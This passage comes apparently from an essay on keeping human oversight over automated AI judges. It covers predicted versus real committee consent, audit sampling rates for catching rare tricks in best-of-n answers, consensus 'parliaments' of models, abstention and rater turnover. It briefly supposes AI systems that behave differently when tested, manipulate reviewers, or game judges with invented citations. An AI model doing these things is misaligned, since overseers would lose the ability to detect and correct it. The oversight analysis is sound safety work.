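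Another objection to this version is that a committee reviewing an AI system's proposals is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable machine could predict its verdict. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. Relying on the prediction might even be safer, because a machine could manipulate real people more easily than it could alter a prediction built into its own decision process.

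But someone would first have to establish that the predictions were accurate, most obviously by asking some real people. One successful test would not show that later predictions will be accurate, because people's values change and a system that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently afterwards. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often to ask people, since both accept that human values come from humans.

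Predicting what people would say is also different from having their consent. An opinion poll can't put anyone in office, however accurately it predicts the election. A machine that perfectly predicted a committee's verdict would meet Schuster and Kilov's demand for epistemic reasons, provided the committee was reliable. But the machine's decision would still lack the committee's authority, because the committee didn't make it.

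### Safeguards after automation

#### Fresh human audits

An audit compares the automated judge's verdicts on a sample of recent cases with the verdicts of raters who had no part in its training. Four hundred random cases are enough to measure ordinary disagreement fairly well. If the raters disagree with the automated judge on 10% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

A random sample is much worse at finding rare tricks. If one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, 400 random checks will miss it about two times in three. The developer should instead check answers that the judge has picked over others. In the earlier example, about 9.5% of the answers picked as the best of 100 contain the trick, so 50 checks have a 99% chance of including at least one. If auditors recognise only a third of the tricks they see, the chance of catching one falls to about 80%. The experiment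 by Wen and colleagues suggests that auditors in a hurry would overlook many tricks, so audits need more time per case than ordinary ratings.

Auditors chosen by the same filter as the original raters will share many of those raters' biases. Their audit can then show whether the machine copies the raters' judgements accurately, but not whether those judgements were right. Auditors chosen by someone other than the developer would provide a more independent check.

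#### Abstaining where raters disagree

An automated judge can pass a case to a person when raters were divided on similar ones, rather than present a narrow majority's view as settled. Dale and Saad propose a related safeguard for powerful systems, a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks that acts only when most or all members agree. For example, they suggest three copies of GPT-4 adjusted to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who gives moral rules and duties priority over consequences) and a defender of common-sense morality. If a misleading argument persuades one member, the others can still block the action.

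This works only if the members make different mistakes. Three copies of one model may share weaknesses. Lukassen and colleagues found a high correlation between different kinds of judges, which suggests that even separate models may make the same mistakes.

A model's own uncertainty could also signal when to abstain. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, irrelevant cues changed 30% of the verdicts that specialised judges gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. But an emotional tone or invented citation in the better answer overturned even confident verdicts.

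Abstaining is also not always neutral. A chatbot that declines to answer has in effect refused the request. A hospital has to give a donated kidney to someone before it stops being usable, so if the system abstains, a person must be available to decide in time. Dale and Saad accept that a large parliament that requires consensus might hardly ever act.

#### Re-selecting raters

Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief held universally in one age can seem absurd in the next. A developer could check for such changes by recruiting a new group of raters every year or two and giving them some old cases along with new ones. If verdicts on the old cases change, the developer should ask the raters for their reasons before retraining the judge, because the change may only reflect a different mix of people.

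The old and new groups of raters should overlap. If some of the original raters judge the same cases again, the developer can separate changes in individuals' judgements from differences between the groups. Choosing new raters for their agreement with the old ones would hide any change.

People who have spent years asking a chatbot for advice may have adopted some of its values. When they become raters, their agreement with the automated judge may partly reflect its earlier influence on them. A developer could compare them with otherwise similar people who rarely use chatbots, though those people may become hard to find as AI use spreads.
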